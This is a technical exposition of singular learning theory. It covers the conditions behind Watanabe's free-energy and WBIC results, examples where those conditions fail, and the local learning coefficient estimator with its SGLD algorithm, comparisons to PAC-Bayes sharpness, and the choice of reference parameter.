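The free-energy expansion and the WBIC theorems hold only for certain models and true distributions. Watanabe proves them under four "Fundamental Conditions", and he also assumes that the examples are independent draws from q and that some parameter w_0 in the interior of the parameter set minimizes the population loss. The fourth condition, relatively finite variance, is the hardest to justify for a neural network trained on real data. If it fails, the tempered-posterior estimate can differ from the volume exponent no matter how large the sample is.

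### The fundamental conditions

The first condition is that the parameter set is compact (closed and bounded) and that finitely many analytic inequalities define its boundary. (A function is analytic if it equals its own Taylor series near each point.) Watanabe uses compactness to discard parameters far from the optimum. He writes the empirical loss gap as K(w) − η_n(w)/√n, where η_n is the sampling noise. On a compact set, the largest value of |η_n| stays bounded in probability as n grows. K(w) is therefore larger than the noise term wherever it is at least n^(−r), with r below 1/2. These parameters contribute less than exp(−√n) to the integral, while the neighbourhood of the optimum contributes a power of n.

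The second condition is that the prior is a non-negative analytic function times a positive smooth one. A single resolution of singularities can then put both the loss gap and the prior into monomial form. If the prior vanishes on the optimal set, its zeros add to the Jacobian exponents h_j, which is how a prior can change λ.

The third condition concerns the log likelihood ratio

f(x, w) = log [p_0(x)/p(x|w)]

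where p_0 is the model's distribution at the optimum. The mean of f over q is the loss gap K(w). Watanabe requires f to be analytic in w, with Taylor coefficients that are functions of x with finite sixth moments. Analyticity makes Hironaka's theorem applicable to K, and the moments control the noise. The number of moments varies between papers: Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, asks for eight.

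The theory uses the independence assumption last, to describe the noise. In the resolved coordinates, K = u^(2k), and the third and fourth conditions together give f = u^k a(x, u) for some analytic a. The noise is then u^k times a sum of n independent random functions of u. This sum divided by √n is the random function ξ_n, whose influence fades as β goes to 0. By a central limit theorem for functions, ξ_n converges to a Gaussian process as n grows.

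### ReLU networks and unbounded weights

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, z) and have a kink at z = 0. This violates the third condition. A model with one threshold b is enough to see how. Let the prediction be max(0, x − b) with unit Gaussian noise, let x be uniform between −1 and 1, and let the true threshold be 0. Averaging over x gives

K(b) = b²/4 − b³/12 for −1 ≤ b ≤ 0

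K(b) = b²/4 − b³/6 for 0 ≤ b ≤ 1

The two pieces have the same value, slope and curvature at b = 0 but different third derivatives, so the loss is piecewise analytic. Watanabe (2022), in *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*, defines the learning coefficient for any piecewise analytic loss. For this loss, the coefficient is 1/2.

The proof does not apply, even though λ exists. For every b, some inputs lie at the kink, so the log likelihood ratio, viewed as a function-valued function of b, has a first derivative but no second. The third condition therefore fails at every b, not only at the true one. The failure is harmless in this example because the loss is still quadratic to leading order. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023), an expanded version of the paper that proposed the estimator, states that the conditions are sufficient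 but not necessary, and that most can be relaxed case by case. For deep ReLU networks, the expansion is therefore plausible but unproved.

Unbounded weights violate the first condition, but this too is often harmless. Watanabe's reduced-rank experiment used Gaussian priors on unbounded weights, and its estimates were close to theory. The violation matters more when the optimum lies at infinity. One example is a classifier with a single weight that gives the label 1 a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−wx)), on data where the label is 1 exactly when x is positive. The loss keeps falling as w grows, so it has no minimum. A bound w ≤ R creates a minimum at w = R, but the loss has a non-zero slope there. Near R, the loss exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to R − w, so λ = 1, twice the largest value possible at an interior minimum of a one-parameter model.

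The local learning coefficient requires weaker assumptions because its definition uses only a closed ball around w*, which is compact and has an analytic boundary even if the weight space is unbounded. The definition still requires w* to be a minimum.

### Relatively finite variance

Lau and colleagues divide the fourth condition into two requirements:

1. All optimal parameters give the same distribution, a property called essential uniqueness.
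2. There is a constant c > 0 such that E[f] ≥ c E[f²], where the means are over the true distribution q.

The second requirement limits the sampling noise. The empirical gap multiplied by n is the sum of n draws of f. Its mean is nK(w), and its variance is at most nE[f²], which the condition bounds by nK(w)/c. The noise therefore has a standard deviation of at most √(nK(w)/c), which is the bound the free-energy expansion relies on. Without the condition, the noise near the optimum can be far larger than the gap.

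*Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2020) shows that the inequality implies essential uniqueness. For two optimal parameters, the mean log likelihood ratio is the difference between their population losses, which is zero. By the inequality, the mean square of the log likelihood ratio is also zero, so the two distributions are the same.

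The condition holds if the truth is realizable. In that case p_0 = q, and the mean of e^(−f) is 1 because p(x|w) integrates to 1, so E[f] = E[f + e^(−f) − 1]. For small f, f + e^(−f) − 1 is about f²/2, so E[f] is about half of E[f²]. The condition also holds if the truth is regular for the model, meaning that the optimum is a single point with a positive definite Hessian. Both E[f] and E[f²] are then of the order of the squared distance from the optimum.

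The remaining true distributions are both unrealizable and singular. Watanabe writes that the condition holds for some of these and fails for others. Networks trained on images or text normally fall in this class, since no setting of the weights reproduces the source of the data exactly and many settings compute the same function. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for their experiments on real data. It holds by construction in their tests on synthetic data, because a network of the same kind generated the labels.

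Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, gives a closely related condition that is easier to interpret. He calls a problem renormalizable if, near the optimum,

L(w) − L(w_0) ≥ A · D(p_0‖p_w)

for some A > 0, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and p_w is the model's distribution at w. A change in the model's distribution must therefore cost loss in proportion to the size of the change. Watanabe uses this inequality to derive the bound on E[f²].

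Regression with Gaussian noise shows when that cost can disappear. Let F be the network's output, F_0 its output at the optimum, and r(x) the part of the true mean that F_0 misses. Then

K(w) = ½E[(F − F_0)²] − E[r(F − F_0)]

and D(p_0‖p_w) is the first term alone. If the network can represent the true mean exactly, r is zero and the condition holds, even if the model has the wrong noise variance. If r is not zero, a change in the output can reduce the error on some inputs by almost as much as it adds elsewhere. The two terms then nearly cancel, and the output can move a long way at almost no loss.

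### A model on a circle

The cancellation is exact in the following example, which is calculated from the definitions, not taken from a published experiment. The true distribution is N(0, I), the standard Gaussian in the plane. The model is N(u(θ), I), where u(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ) is a point on the unit circle. The model's mean is therefore never at the origin, which is the true mean.

Every point of the circle is equally far from the origin, so the population loss L(θ) = log 2π + 3/2 is constant and every θ is optimal. Different angles give different distributions, so essential uniqueness fails. Every parameter's loss is within ε of the minimum for every ε > 0, so the low-loss volume does not shrink as ε decreases, and its exponent is 0.

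The empirical loss is not constant. If x̄ is the sample mean,

L_n(θ) = c − x̄·u(θ)

where c does not depend on θ. Since x̄ is almost never exactly zero, L_n has a minimum at the angle θ̂ that points in the direction of x̄. The scaled rise in loss from there is

nβ[L_n(θ) − L_n(θ̂)] = κ[1 − cos(θ − θ̂)], with κ = nβ|x̄|

For large κ, the tempered posterior is a narrow Gaussian around θ̂, and the right side has a mean of about 1/2, as in a regular model with one parameter.

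The length of x̄ averages √(π/(2n)), so with n = 10⁵ and β = 1/log n, κ is about 34 and the estimate is 0.50. More data do not correct the estimate, because κ grows like √n/log n. The estimator has measured a basin that comes from this sample, and another sample would put the basin at a different angle.

The free energy contains a third number. With a uniform prior on θ,

F_n = nL_n(θ̂) + ¼ log n + O_P(1)

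The coefficient of log n in F_n is 1/4 instead of 1/2 because the curvature of L_n at θ̂ is |x̄|, which shrinks like 1/√n. WBIC is nL_n(θ̂) + ½ log n to the same order, so it exceeds F_n by an amount that grows with n. In this model, the volume exponent is 0, the free energy coefficient is 1/4, and the tempered-posterior estimate is 1/2. All three would be equal if the fundamental conditions held.

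The estimate goes to 0 only if β shrinks faster than 1/√n. At β = n^(−3/4) and n = 10⁵, κ and the estimate are both about 0.07. But the estimate at β = 1/log n does not show that a smaller β is needed, because 1/2 is an ordinary value for a model with one parameter.

### Unrealizable truths with one optimal distribution

Watanabe's 2010 paper on renormalizability contains a positive result. If the problem is renormalizable, the usual laws hold even when the truth is both unrealizable and singular. In particular, the average training loss under the tempered posterior is

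L(w_0) + (λ/β − ν)/n

to leading order, where ν is the singular fluctuation, so the downward bias of βν that Imai identified remains.

The size of that bias does depend on realizability. For a regular model, λ = d/2 whether or not the truth is realizable, but ν = tr(IJ⁻¹)/2, where I is the mean outer product of the gradient of log p(x|w) at the optimum and J is the Hessian of the loss. If the truth is realizable, I = J and ν = d/2. Suppose a Gaussian model assumes a variance of 1 and estimates only the mean, but the data have variance 4. Then I = 4, J = 1 and ν = 2. At a million examples with β = 1/log n, the shortfall is 0.145, or 29 per cent of λ = 1/2, compared with 7 per cent when the assumed variance is correct.

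In the same paper, Watanabe works through a failure with only one optimal parameter. The truth is again N(0, I), and the model is a Gaussian centred at

(a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1))

This curve touches the unit circle at a = 0, and its squared distance from the origin is 1 + a⁴. The loss gap is a⁴/2, so λ = 1/4. But the centre moves at first order in a, so E[f²] is about a². The ratio of E[f] to E[f²] is therefore about a²/2, which goes to 0 at the optimum, so no constant c satisfies the inequality.

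To leading order, n times the empirical gap is

na⁴/2 − √n ξa

where ξ is a standard normal variable that depends on the sample. The noise moves the minimum to about (ξ/(2√n))^(1/3), at a distance of order n^(−1/6) from the true optimum. The region where the population gap is below 1/n has a width of order n^(−1/4), which is much smaller. Watanabe finds that the excess loss on new data is of order n^(−2/3) instead of 1/n. At a million examples, and leaving constants aside, that is a hundred times as large. The functional variance, from which one would estimate ν, grows like n^(1/3) instead of settling down.

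The same expression determines the tempered-posterior estimate. At β = 1/log n, the noise dominates for large n, so the posterior concentrates around the displaced minimum. The empirical loss is quadratic there, and its mean scaled rise from that minimum tends to 1/2. At β = 1/√n, the noise fades fast enough for the estimate to tend to the correct value, 1/4. Under relatively finite variance, the estimate would tend to λ with both schedules. Comparing estimates at several temperatures could therefore reveal that this condition fails, although estimates can also vary with temperature when it holds, for example if the multiplicity is above 1.

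There is no general theory of the non-renormalizable case. Watanabe suspected that a broader law covers both the renormalizable and non-renormalizable cases, and left it to future work. His 2022 paper gives the free-energy expansion for true distributions that the model cannot reproduce, but still under the assumption that every optimal parameter gives the same distribution.

### Several optimal distributions

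Nagayasu and Watanabe study a model with finitely many optimal distributions. Their example is a single sigmoid unit, 1/(1 + exp(−(ax + b))), fitted to a function that rises from 0 to 1, stays flat, and falls back to 0. The unit can follow the rise or the fall but not both. The two fits have equal population loss by symmetry, and their parameters, found numerically, are (a, b) = (5.13, 7.71) and (−5.13, 7.71).

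Nagayasu and Watanabe divide the parameter space into one region for each optimal distribution and assume relatively finite variance within each region. The marginal likelihood is the sum of the regional ones. Although the population losses at the optima are equal, the values of nL_n differ by amounts of order √n, because different distributions fit the same sample differently. One region therefore holds almost all of the posterior, and the sample decides which. The mean free energy becomes

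E[F_n] = nL(w_0) − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂ − 1) log log n + O(1)

Here μ is the mean of the largest of several correlated Gaussian variables, one for each optimal distribution. λ̂ is the average of the regional coefficients, weighted by the probability that each region fits the sample best; in this formula it is not an estimate. If there are two regions, with coefficients 1 and 3, and each is equally likely to fit best, λ̂ is 2, which is not the coefficient of either region.

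The √n term limits what λ can explain about the posterior. Suppose two optima have equal population losses but coefficients that differ by 10, and the log likelihood ratio between them has a standard deviation of 0.5 per example. At a million examples, the difference between their values of nL_n has a standard deviation of 500, while their values of λ log n differ by only 138. Sampling noise will therefore usually affect which optimum the posterior favors more than the difference in λ does. If the two optima give the same distribution, their values of nL_n are exactly equal, so λ determines which one the posterior favors.

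Separate optima cause no difficulty for a local coefficient, because Lau and colleagues require relatively finite variance only inside the ball around w*. In the sigmoid example, a small enough ball around either solution excludes the other. Shrinking the ball does not help on the circle, where optimal distributions lie arbitrarily close to each other, or at the point where Watanabe's curve touches it. A trained network could have the same problem if moving along a continuous path of almost constant loss reduced errors on some inputs and increased them on others.

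### The true distribution as a choice

So far q has been a real but unknown distribution. Watanabe's 2022 paper gives an interpretation that assumes less. Anyone who writes down a prior and a model with independent examples treats the data as exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint probability. By de Finetti's theorem, exchangeable data behave like independent draws from a distribution q that is itself drawn at random. The mathematics is the same whether q exists in the world or only in the analysis. Watanabe adds that methods for evaluating models on dependent data, such as time series, are still incomplete.

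On this reading, a learning coefficient is defined for a set of weights together with a distribution. If we take q in the circle example to be the empirical distribution of the 10⁵ points, the population loss is L_n itself, and 1/2 is the correct coefficient at θ̂. The estimate was wrong only for the Gaussian that generated the points.

Researchers can also change the distribution deliberately. For example, the model y = ax_1 + b²x_2 plus noise, with a true function of zero and independent inputs of mean 0 and variance 1, has a loss gap of (a² + b⁴)/2, so λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 at the origin. On data where x_2 is always zero, the gap is a²/2 and λ = 1/2. On data where x_1 is always zero, the gap is b⁴/2 and λ = 1/4. All three values are correct for the same weights, because the loss depends on different parameters under each distribution.

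*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to language models. Its data-refined coefficient replaces the training distribution q with another distribution q′ but keeps the trained weights w*. The estimator uses examples from q′ for both the sampler's gradient steps and the average loss. Sampling only one component's weights and holding the rest fixed gives a weight-refined coefficient, and the two refinements can be combined.

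Wang and colleagues studied a transformer with two layers of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Two heads in the second layer were induction heads, which continue a pattern that has occurred earlier in the text. At the end of training, these two heads had nearly identical weight-refined estimates on the training distribution, but on GitHub code one had a significantly higher estimate than the other. The researchers then disabled each head in turn and looked at which predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher estimate on code, these predictions more often involved punctuation and special characters.

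Wang and colleagues predicted that heads that mainly store common word sequences would have lower coefficients on code, where many of those sequences are rare, and they found this. A lower coefficient on code does not mean that the network as a whole is simpler, and the estimates on code and on the full distribution are not approximations of each other.

Changing q to q′ can also invalidate the measurement. The definition requires w* to be a local minimum of the loss on q′, but training on a mixture ensures at most that w* is a local minimum of the loss on the mixture. For example, suppose a model with one weight has loss (w − 1)² on code and (w + 1)² on prose. Training on equal amounts of both leads to w = 0, where the code loss still has a slope of −2. Samples drawn using the code loss would drift towards w = 1, and their average loss would fall below the loss at w = 0. The estimate would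 then be negative, which is impossible for a volume exponent.

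## From the whole parameter space to one trained network (2023)

WBIC in its original form is of little use for measuring a large trained network. It averages over the posterior on the whole parameter space. Furman and Lau (2024) point out in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that the sampler therefore has to find the global minima in a high-dimensional space and then sample around them. Watanabe's largest test network had 72 parameters. With millions of parameters, a chain that starts at the trained weights may stay near them in any practical run, and a chain that starts elsewhere may never reach a comparable loss.

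Even a perfect sampler of the whole parameter space would return the wrong quantity for studying one trained network. The global λ is a property of the model and the true distribution, so it is the same for every network with a given architecture and data source, whatever training found. In the example with an optimal line and an isolated optimal point, the sampler would return the point's 1/4 even if the optimizer had stopped on the line, where the coefficient is 1/2. Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023), in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, argue that the local value is also more interesting for studying training, since it describes one specific model as it moves through the loss landscape.

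Lau, Murfet and Wei therefore localized WBIC in August 2023. They started from the free energy of a ball around w* and replaced one quantity after another until they only had to compute an average loss.

### From the ball to the formula

Let B be a small closed ball around a local minimum w* of the population loss. Its free energy is

F_n(B) = −log ∫_B exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw

and for large n

F_n(B) = nL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n − (m−1) log log n + O_P(1)

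where m is the local multiplicity. This step is an asymptotic theorem, Watanabe's expansion with the ball as the entire parameter space. Besides relatively finite variance inside the ball, Lau and colleagues require that no equally good parameter in the ball has a lower coefficient than w*. A small enough ball always satisfies this. In the tanh network, a ball around a point with λ = 1 has a coefficient of 2/3 if it reaches the origin.

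Solving for λ(w*) and dropping the smaller terms gives what Lau and colleagues call the idealized estimator:

λ̂_ideal(w*) = [F_n(B) − nL_n(w*)] / log n

The idealized estimate is correct only asymptotically, because the constant term in F_n(B) contributes an error that shrinks like 1/log n. Suppose the loss is quadratic with curvature 100 in every direction and the prior density is 1. With a million examples, and ignoring sampling noise, the estimate is 20 per cent too high for any number of parameters. It is also impractical because F_n(B) is a high-dimensional integral, and confining a sampler to the ball makes it no easier to compute.

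To avoid the hard boundary, Lau and colleagues replace the ball and the prior with a Gaussian factor centred at w*:

F_n(w*, γ) = −log ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ_γ(w − w*) dw, where φ_γ(v) ∝ exp(−γ‖v‖²/2)

A larger γ holds the parameters closer to w*. Lau and colleagues also use γ for the radius of the ball, where a larger value loosens the constraint. The new free energy has an expansion of the same form with some coefficient λ̃(w*), and they conjecture that λ̃(w*) = λ(w*) under conditions on γ that they leave to future work.

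The difficulty is the Gaussian's tails, which extend beyond the ball. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) proves that a WBIC-based estimator over a suitable region around w* converges in probability to the region's coefficient for every positive analytic prior, including a Gaussian cut off at the edge of the ball. The result is for regret, a policy's shortfall in expected reward, rather than a log loss. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, also define the estimator on a compact neighbourhood, where Watanabe's WBIC theorem applies. Their experiments use the Gaussian without a cut-off, which they acknowledge deviates from the theory.

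Without a boundary, samples can reach places where the loss is lower than at w*. Lau and colleagues warn that this can make the estimate negative even when w* is a local minimum. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) describes the estimate as strictly positive because w* is a local minimum of L_n, but that follows only if the samples stay where L_n is at least L_n(w*).

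The last replacement removes the integral. The localized tempered posterior has density

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(w) − γ‖w − w*‖²/2), with β = 1/log n

and the mean of nL_n(w) under it is the local WBIC, which takes the place of F_n(w*, γ). This step is asymptotic. By a direct extension of Watanabe's proofs, according to Lau and colleagues, both quantities begin with nL_n(w*) + λ̃(w*) log n. Substituting the local WBIC into the idealized estimator gives

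λ̂(w*) = (E[nL_n(w)] − nL_n(w*)) / log n = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*))

where the second equality is exact, because β = 1/log n.

Replacing F_n with a mean loss also removes a source of error. In the quadratic example, if γ is small compared with nβ times the curvature, each direction contributes 1/2 to nβ times the mean rise in loss, whatever its curvature, so the 20 per cent error disappears. The formula is the average given by the Gamma law, with the empirical loss gap in place of the population gap.

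The formula therefore also works at other values of β_0/log n. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) uses such values because the sampler behaves better there. The prefactor printed in Furman and Lau mistakenly has 1/β instead of β, which would make the result 191 times too large at a million examples.

β multiplies the loss but not the Gaussian term. The Gaussian stands in for the prior, and tempering flattens only the likelihood. If β multiplied both, a nominal γ of 1 would act like 0.072 at a million examples, and the Gaussian would be 3.7 times as wide. In a direction with curvature h, the localized tempered posterior has precision nβh + γ, so lowering β at fixed γ gives the Gaussian more influence relative to the loss.

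### The algorithm

The formula doesn't specify how to compute the mean. Standard Markov chain samplers need the gradient over the whole data set at every step. Lau and colleagues instead use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. SGLD takes gradient steps on minibatches, small random subsets of the data, and adds Gaussian noise. Each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training.

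The inputs are the trained weights w*, the n examples, the strength γ, a step size ε, a minibatch size b and a number of steps.

1. Set β = 1/log n and start at w = w*.
2. Draw a minibatch B of b examples. Compute its mean loss L_B(w), record it, and compute the gradient ∇L_B(w).
3. Draw a noise vector η whose coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance ε. Replace w with w − (ε/2)[nβ∇L_B(w) + γ(w − w*)] + η.
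4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the chosen number of steps.
5. Discard the losses from before the chain settled, and average the rest.
6. Compute L_n(w*) on all n examples, subtract it from the average, and multiply by nβ.

Without the noise η, step 3 would be gradient descent on nβL_n(w) + γ‖w − w*‖²/2. The noise keeps the chain from settling at the minimum. With full gradients and very small steps, the chain approximates a continuous diffusion whose stationary distribution, under mild conditions, is the localized tempered posterior. Minibatches also add gradient noise, but its variance per step scales as ε², while the variance of η scales as ε, so minibatch noise matters little when ε is small.

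In one set of experiments, Lau and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient of a ResNet18 image classifier trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. For the estimate, they used ε = 2 × 10⁻⁷, minibatches of 2048 and γ = 1. With nβ equal to 4621, each sampling step moves the weights like a training step with a learning rate of 0.00046 and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00045 to every weight.

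Suppose that, for a network trained on 50,000 examples, L_n(w*) is 0.0200 and the recorded losses average 0.0525 once the chain has settled. The gap is 0.0325, and

λ̂ = 4621 × 0.0325 ≈ 150

The other form of the formula also gives 150. The local WBIC is 50,000 × 0.0525 = 2625 and nL_n(w*) is 1000, so the estimate is their difference, 1625, divided by log 50,000 = 10.82. An error of 0.001 in either loss would change the estimate by 4.6.

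Recording the losses in step 2 requires no extra computation, because computing the gradient already requires them. Evaluating L_n(w) on all the data at every step of the ResNet experiment would require about 24 times as many examples. If the minibatch is a fresh random draw, L_B(w) is an unbiased estimate of L_n(w), since w was fixed before the draw. Recording the same minibatch's loss after step 3 would tend to give too low a value, because the gradient step has just reduced the loss on those examples.

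However, minibatch losses are noisy, and the factor nβ magnifies the noise. If the losses of single examples have a standard deviation of 1, the mean loss of a minibatch of 500 has a standard deviation of 0.045. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so the minibatch noise in the estimate of λ has a standard deviation of about 3200. Averaging 10,000 independent minibatches reduces this only to 32. In practice, Lau and colleagues shuffle the data once and split it into consecutive minibatches. Each example then counts exactly once in a complete pass, so most of this noise cancels.

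According to Lau and colleagues, the step size matters most. If ε is too small, the chain does not spread out in the available time and the estimate is too low. If ε is too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or make the chain diverge. To check the step size, they compute the acceptance probability from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, a sampler that rejects some Langevin steps to correct such errors. They do not reject any steps themselves, and they recommend an average probability between 0.9 and 0.95. Their appendix advises increasing ε when the average is below this range, but ε should be decreased, because a low acceptance probability is a symptom of steps that are too large. They also recommend running the chain until the loss stops rising, because even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate. In the ResNet and linear network experiments, they kept only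 the last 10 per cent of each chain.

No theorem guarantees that SGLD samples the right distribution here. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the known proofs of global convergence restrict how fast the gradient of the log density may grow, typically to linear growth. The loss of an N-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so with two or more layers its gradient grows faster than linearly. They also cite a 2011 result that the full-gradient version of the algorithm diverges under such growth. SGLD still recovers known coefficients in practice, and they describe why it does so as an open theoretical problem.

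### From ordering minima to measuring them

The original paper of August 2023 claimed only that, for networks, the estimates rank minima correctly by degeneracy. Its evidence that the values were correct came from models with two parameters. For networks with about two million parameters, it showed that repeated runs agreed with each other. Hoogland and van Wingerden, who introduced the method to AI safety researchers that autumn, wrote that they cared less about an unbiased estimate than about ordinality, meaning that a minimum with a larger λ should get a larger λ̂. They listed checking the estimated values as an immediate priority.

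Repeated runs can agree on a wrong value. In February 2024, Zach Furman and Lau wrote that the original evidence did not make clear whether the estimator was accurate, particularly for large networks. They tested it on deep linear networks, whose coefficients Miki Aoyagi had just derived. Lau and colleagues, now joined by Furman and George Wang, published a revised paper in 2025 at AISTATS, a conference on statistics and machine learning. They claim that the estimator gives accurate values in linear networks with up to 100 million parameters.

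The formula for λ̂ did not change between the versions. The stronger claim matters because some uses of λ depend on its actual value. An estimator that is always 30 per cent too low still orders minima correctly, but it gives the wrong value for how much extra loss a more degenerate minimum can have and still be favoured in the trade-off between nL_n and λ log n. For ResNet18, whose true coefficient is unknown, Lau and colleagues still rely on relative values. They compare networks that differ in one training setting and use the same sampler settings for all of them.

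### Comparison with PAC-Bayes flatness

Earlier work had measured how much the loss rises under random perturbations. PAC-Bayes theory bounds the error on new data for a predictor with random weights, such as the trained weights plus noise. One such bound, in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017), depends on the expected sharpness, which is the mean rise in training loss under the noise, and on the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the distribution of the noisy weights to a prior. The noise is a spherical Gaussian with a fixed variance σ². *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) includes 1/σ² among its flatness measures, so a minimum that tolerates larger perturbations counts as flatter.

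Apart from the factor nβ, λ̂ has the same form as expected sharpness, as Lau and colleagues note. The difference is the distribution over which the loss is averaged. For a spherical Gaussian around w*, the first-order terms of the loss cancel on average, and the second-order terms give

E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*) ≈ ½σ² tr H

where H is the Hessian of the loss at w*. This depends on the curvatures, and λ̂ at a quadratic minimum does not. In a direction with curvature h, the tempered posterior has variance 1/(nβh) if γ is negligible, so it spreads widely where the loss is flat and narrowly where it is steep. The contribution to λ̂ is nβ · ½h · 1/(nβh) = 1/2 for every h. Take two directions with curvatures 100 and 1, and let nβ = 1000 and σ² = 0.001. After multiplication by nβ, the fixed Gaussian gives 50.5 and the tempered posterior gives 1.

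With a fixed Gaussian, the expected sharpness therefore depends on how the weights are scaled, as the Hessian trace does. For the linear network f(x) = abx and small σ, it is about 50 times higher at (a, b) = (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), although both compute the same function.

At a degenerate minimum, the shape of the distribution matters as well as its width. For the gap w_1²w_2⁴, the Hessian at the origin is zero and the gap's mean under the Gaussian is exactly 3σ⁶. With a million examples and β = 1/log n, multiplying this mean by nβ gives 0.003 for σ = 0.05, 0.22 for σ = 0.1 and 13.9 for σ = 0.2. The tempered posterior on the square gives 0.242, close to the true 1/4, and requires no choice of σ. Its samples lie along the cross-shaped low-loss region, some almost one unit from the origin. A spherical Gaussian wide enough to reach those points would put most of its weight off the axes, where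 the loss is high.

The tempered posterior does have a special place in PAC-Bayes theory. For any distribution Q over the weights,

nβE_Q[L_n(w)] + KL(Q‖prior) = F_n(β) + KL(Q‖tempered posterior)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and F_n(β) is the tempered free energy. The right side is smallest when Q is the tempered posterior, which therefore strikes the best balance between the loss and the divergence from the prior. When m = 1, the rise in loss then contributes about λ to the left side, and the divergence contributes about λ(log(nβ) − 1) plus a constant. If Q has to be a spherical Gaussian and the prior is flat, the best σ for the gap w_1²w_2⁴ is about 0.107 at a million examples. The rise in loss then contributes 1/3 instead of 1/4.

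## Measuring from a trained parameter instead of a true minimum

Lau and colleagues define the estimator λ̂(w*) at a local minimum w* of the population loss L. For a real network, nobody can locate w* because L depends on the unknown distribution q. Researchers instead start from the weights reached by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on the same n examples that the sampler will use. If training converged, those weights are a minimum ŵ of the empirical loss L_n, which generally differs from the nearby minimum w_0 of L. If training stopped early, they are not a minimum of either loss. Using ŵ instead of w_0 usually does little harm, and in a regular model it removes an error. Stopping early is more serious because it can make the estimate negative.

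### Using the data twice

In a regular model, measuring from the trained parameter ŵ improves the estimate, contrary to Lau and colleagues' remark that it loses something because the same data choose the reference point and evaluate it. Measured from the true minimum w_0, the estimate is d/2 − βχ²_d/2. The χ² term disappears when the estimate is measured from ŵ, which leaves the correct value, d/2, to leading order. With d = 10 and n = 10⁵, the estimate from ŵ is 5.0, while the estimate from w_0 averages 4.57 with a standard deviation of 0.19 across data sets.

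Measuring from ŵ instead of w_0 helps more when the model is wrong about the noise. In the Gaussian model that assumes a variance of 1 for data with variance 4, estimates measured from w_0 fell short by an average of 29 per cent at a million examples. Measuring from ŵ gives an estimate of 1/2 whatever the variance of the data.

The two losses in the formula have to come from the same examples. Computing only the reference loss on fresh examples, to avoid the double use, would add a large random error. In a ten-dimensional Gaussian model with unknown mean, the total losses of two samples of 10⁵ examples differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1000. Multiplying by β gives an error of about 87 in an estimate of 5. Evaluating both losses on fresh examples is safe, because the draws scatter symmetrically around ŵ. The convergence proof in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning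 and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* uses the population loss for both terms and measures from a population minimum. In the regular example, this version averages 5.43, an error of the same size as before but with the opposite sign.

In a singular model the errors cancel only partly. For the same draws, moving the reference from w_0 to ŵ raises the estimate by β[nL_n(w_0) − nL_n(ŵ)]. Near w_0, nL_n(w) − nL_n(w_0) has the form s − √s ξ_n, with s = nK(w), so it is at least −ξ_n²/4. Since the noise ξ_n is bounded in probability, the increase is at most of order 1/log n in probability, and the estimates from both references converge to λ.

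For the Gaussian with mean b² and a true mean of zero, λ = 1/4, and the choice between w_0 and ŵ still affects the estimate at a million examples. If the sample mean is one standard error below zero, b = 0 minimizes both the population loss and the empirical loss, so the estimate is 0.305 from either point. If the sample mean is one standard error above zero, the estimate is 0.175 from w_0 and 0.211 from ŵ. Averaged over data sets, the estimate is 0.240 from w_0 and 0.258 from ŵ. Measuring from ŵ instead of w_0 therefore changes the bias from negative to positive and reduces, but does not eliminate, the spread between data sets.

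Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, avoid choosing a reference parameter at all. They subtract the training loss of the Bayesian prediction, which averages p(x|w) over the ordinary posterior:

λ̂_T = (WBIC − nT_n)/log n, where T_n = −(1/n) Σ log E¹[p(X_i|w)]

and E¹ is the posterior mean at β = 1. They prove that λ̂_T converges to λ, because nT_n differs from nL_n(w_0) by a bounded amount. In a regular, realizable model nT_n equals nL_n(ŵ) to leading order, so λ̂_T shares the advantage of measuring from ŵ.

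They compared it with the formulas of Watanabe and Imai, which also need no reference loss. For the comparison, they fitted a mixture of two Poisson distributions to 750 draws from a single Poisson distribution, a case where the true coefficient is 3/4.

| Estimator | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Takio and Suzuki's λ̂_T | 0.758 | 0.066 |
| Imai's variance | 0.754 | 0.131 |
| Watanabe's two temperatures, β_0 = 1 and 1.5 | 0.777 | 0.230 |

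Watanabe's formula is noisy because it divides by the difference between two values of 1/β, here a third of log n, while λ̂_T divides by log n. Imai's formula is more sensitive to a faulty chain because it uses a variance, which squares the deviations of outliers. In one run on a Gaussian mixture with λ = 1.25, Imai's formula gave 4.07 and λ̂_T gave 1.59.

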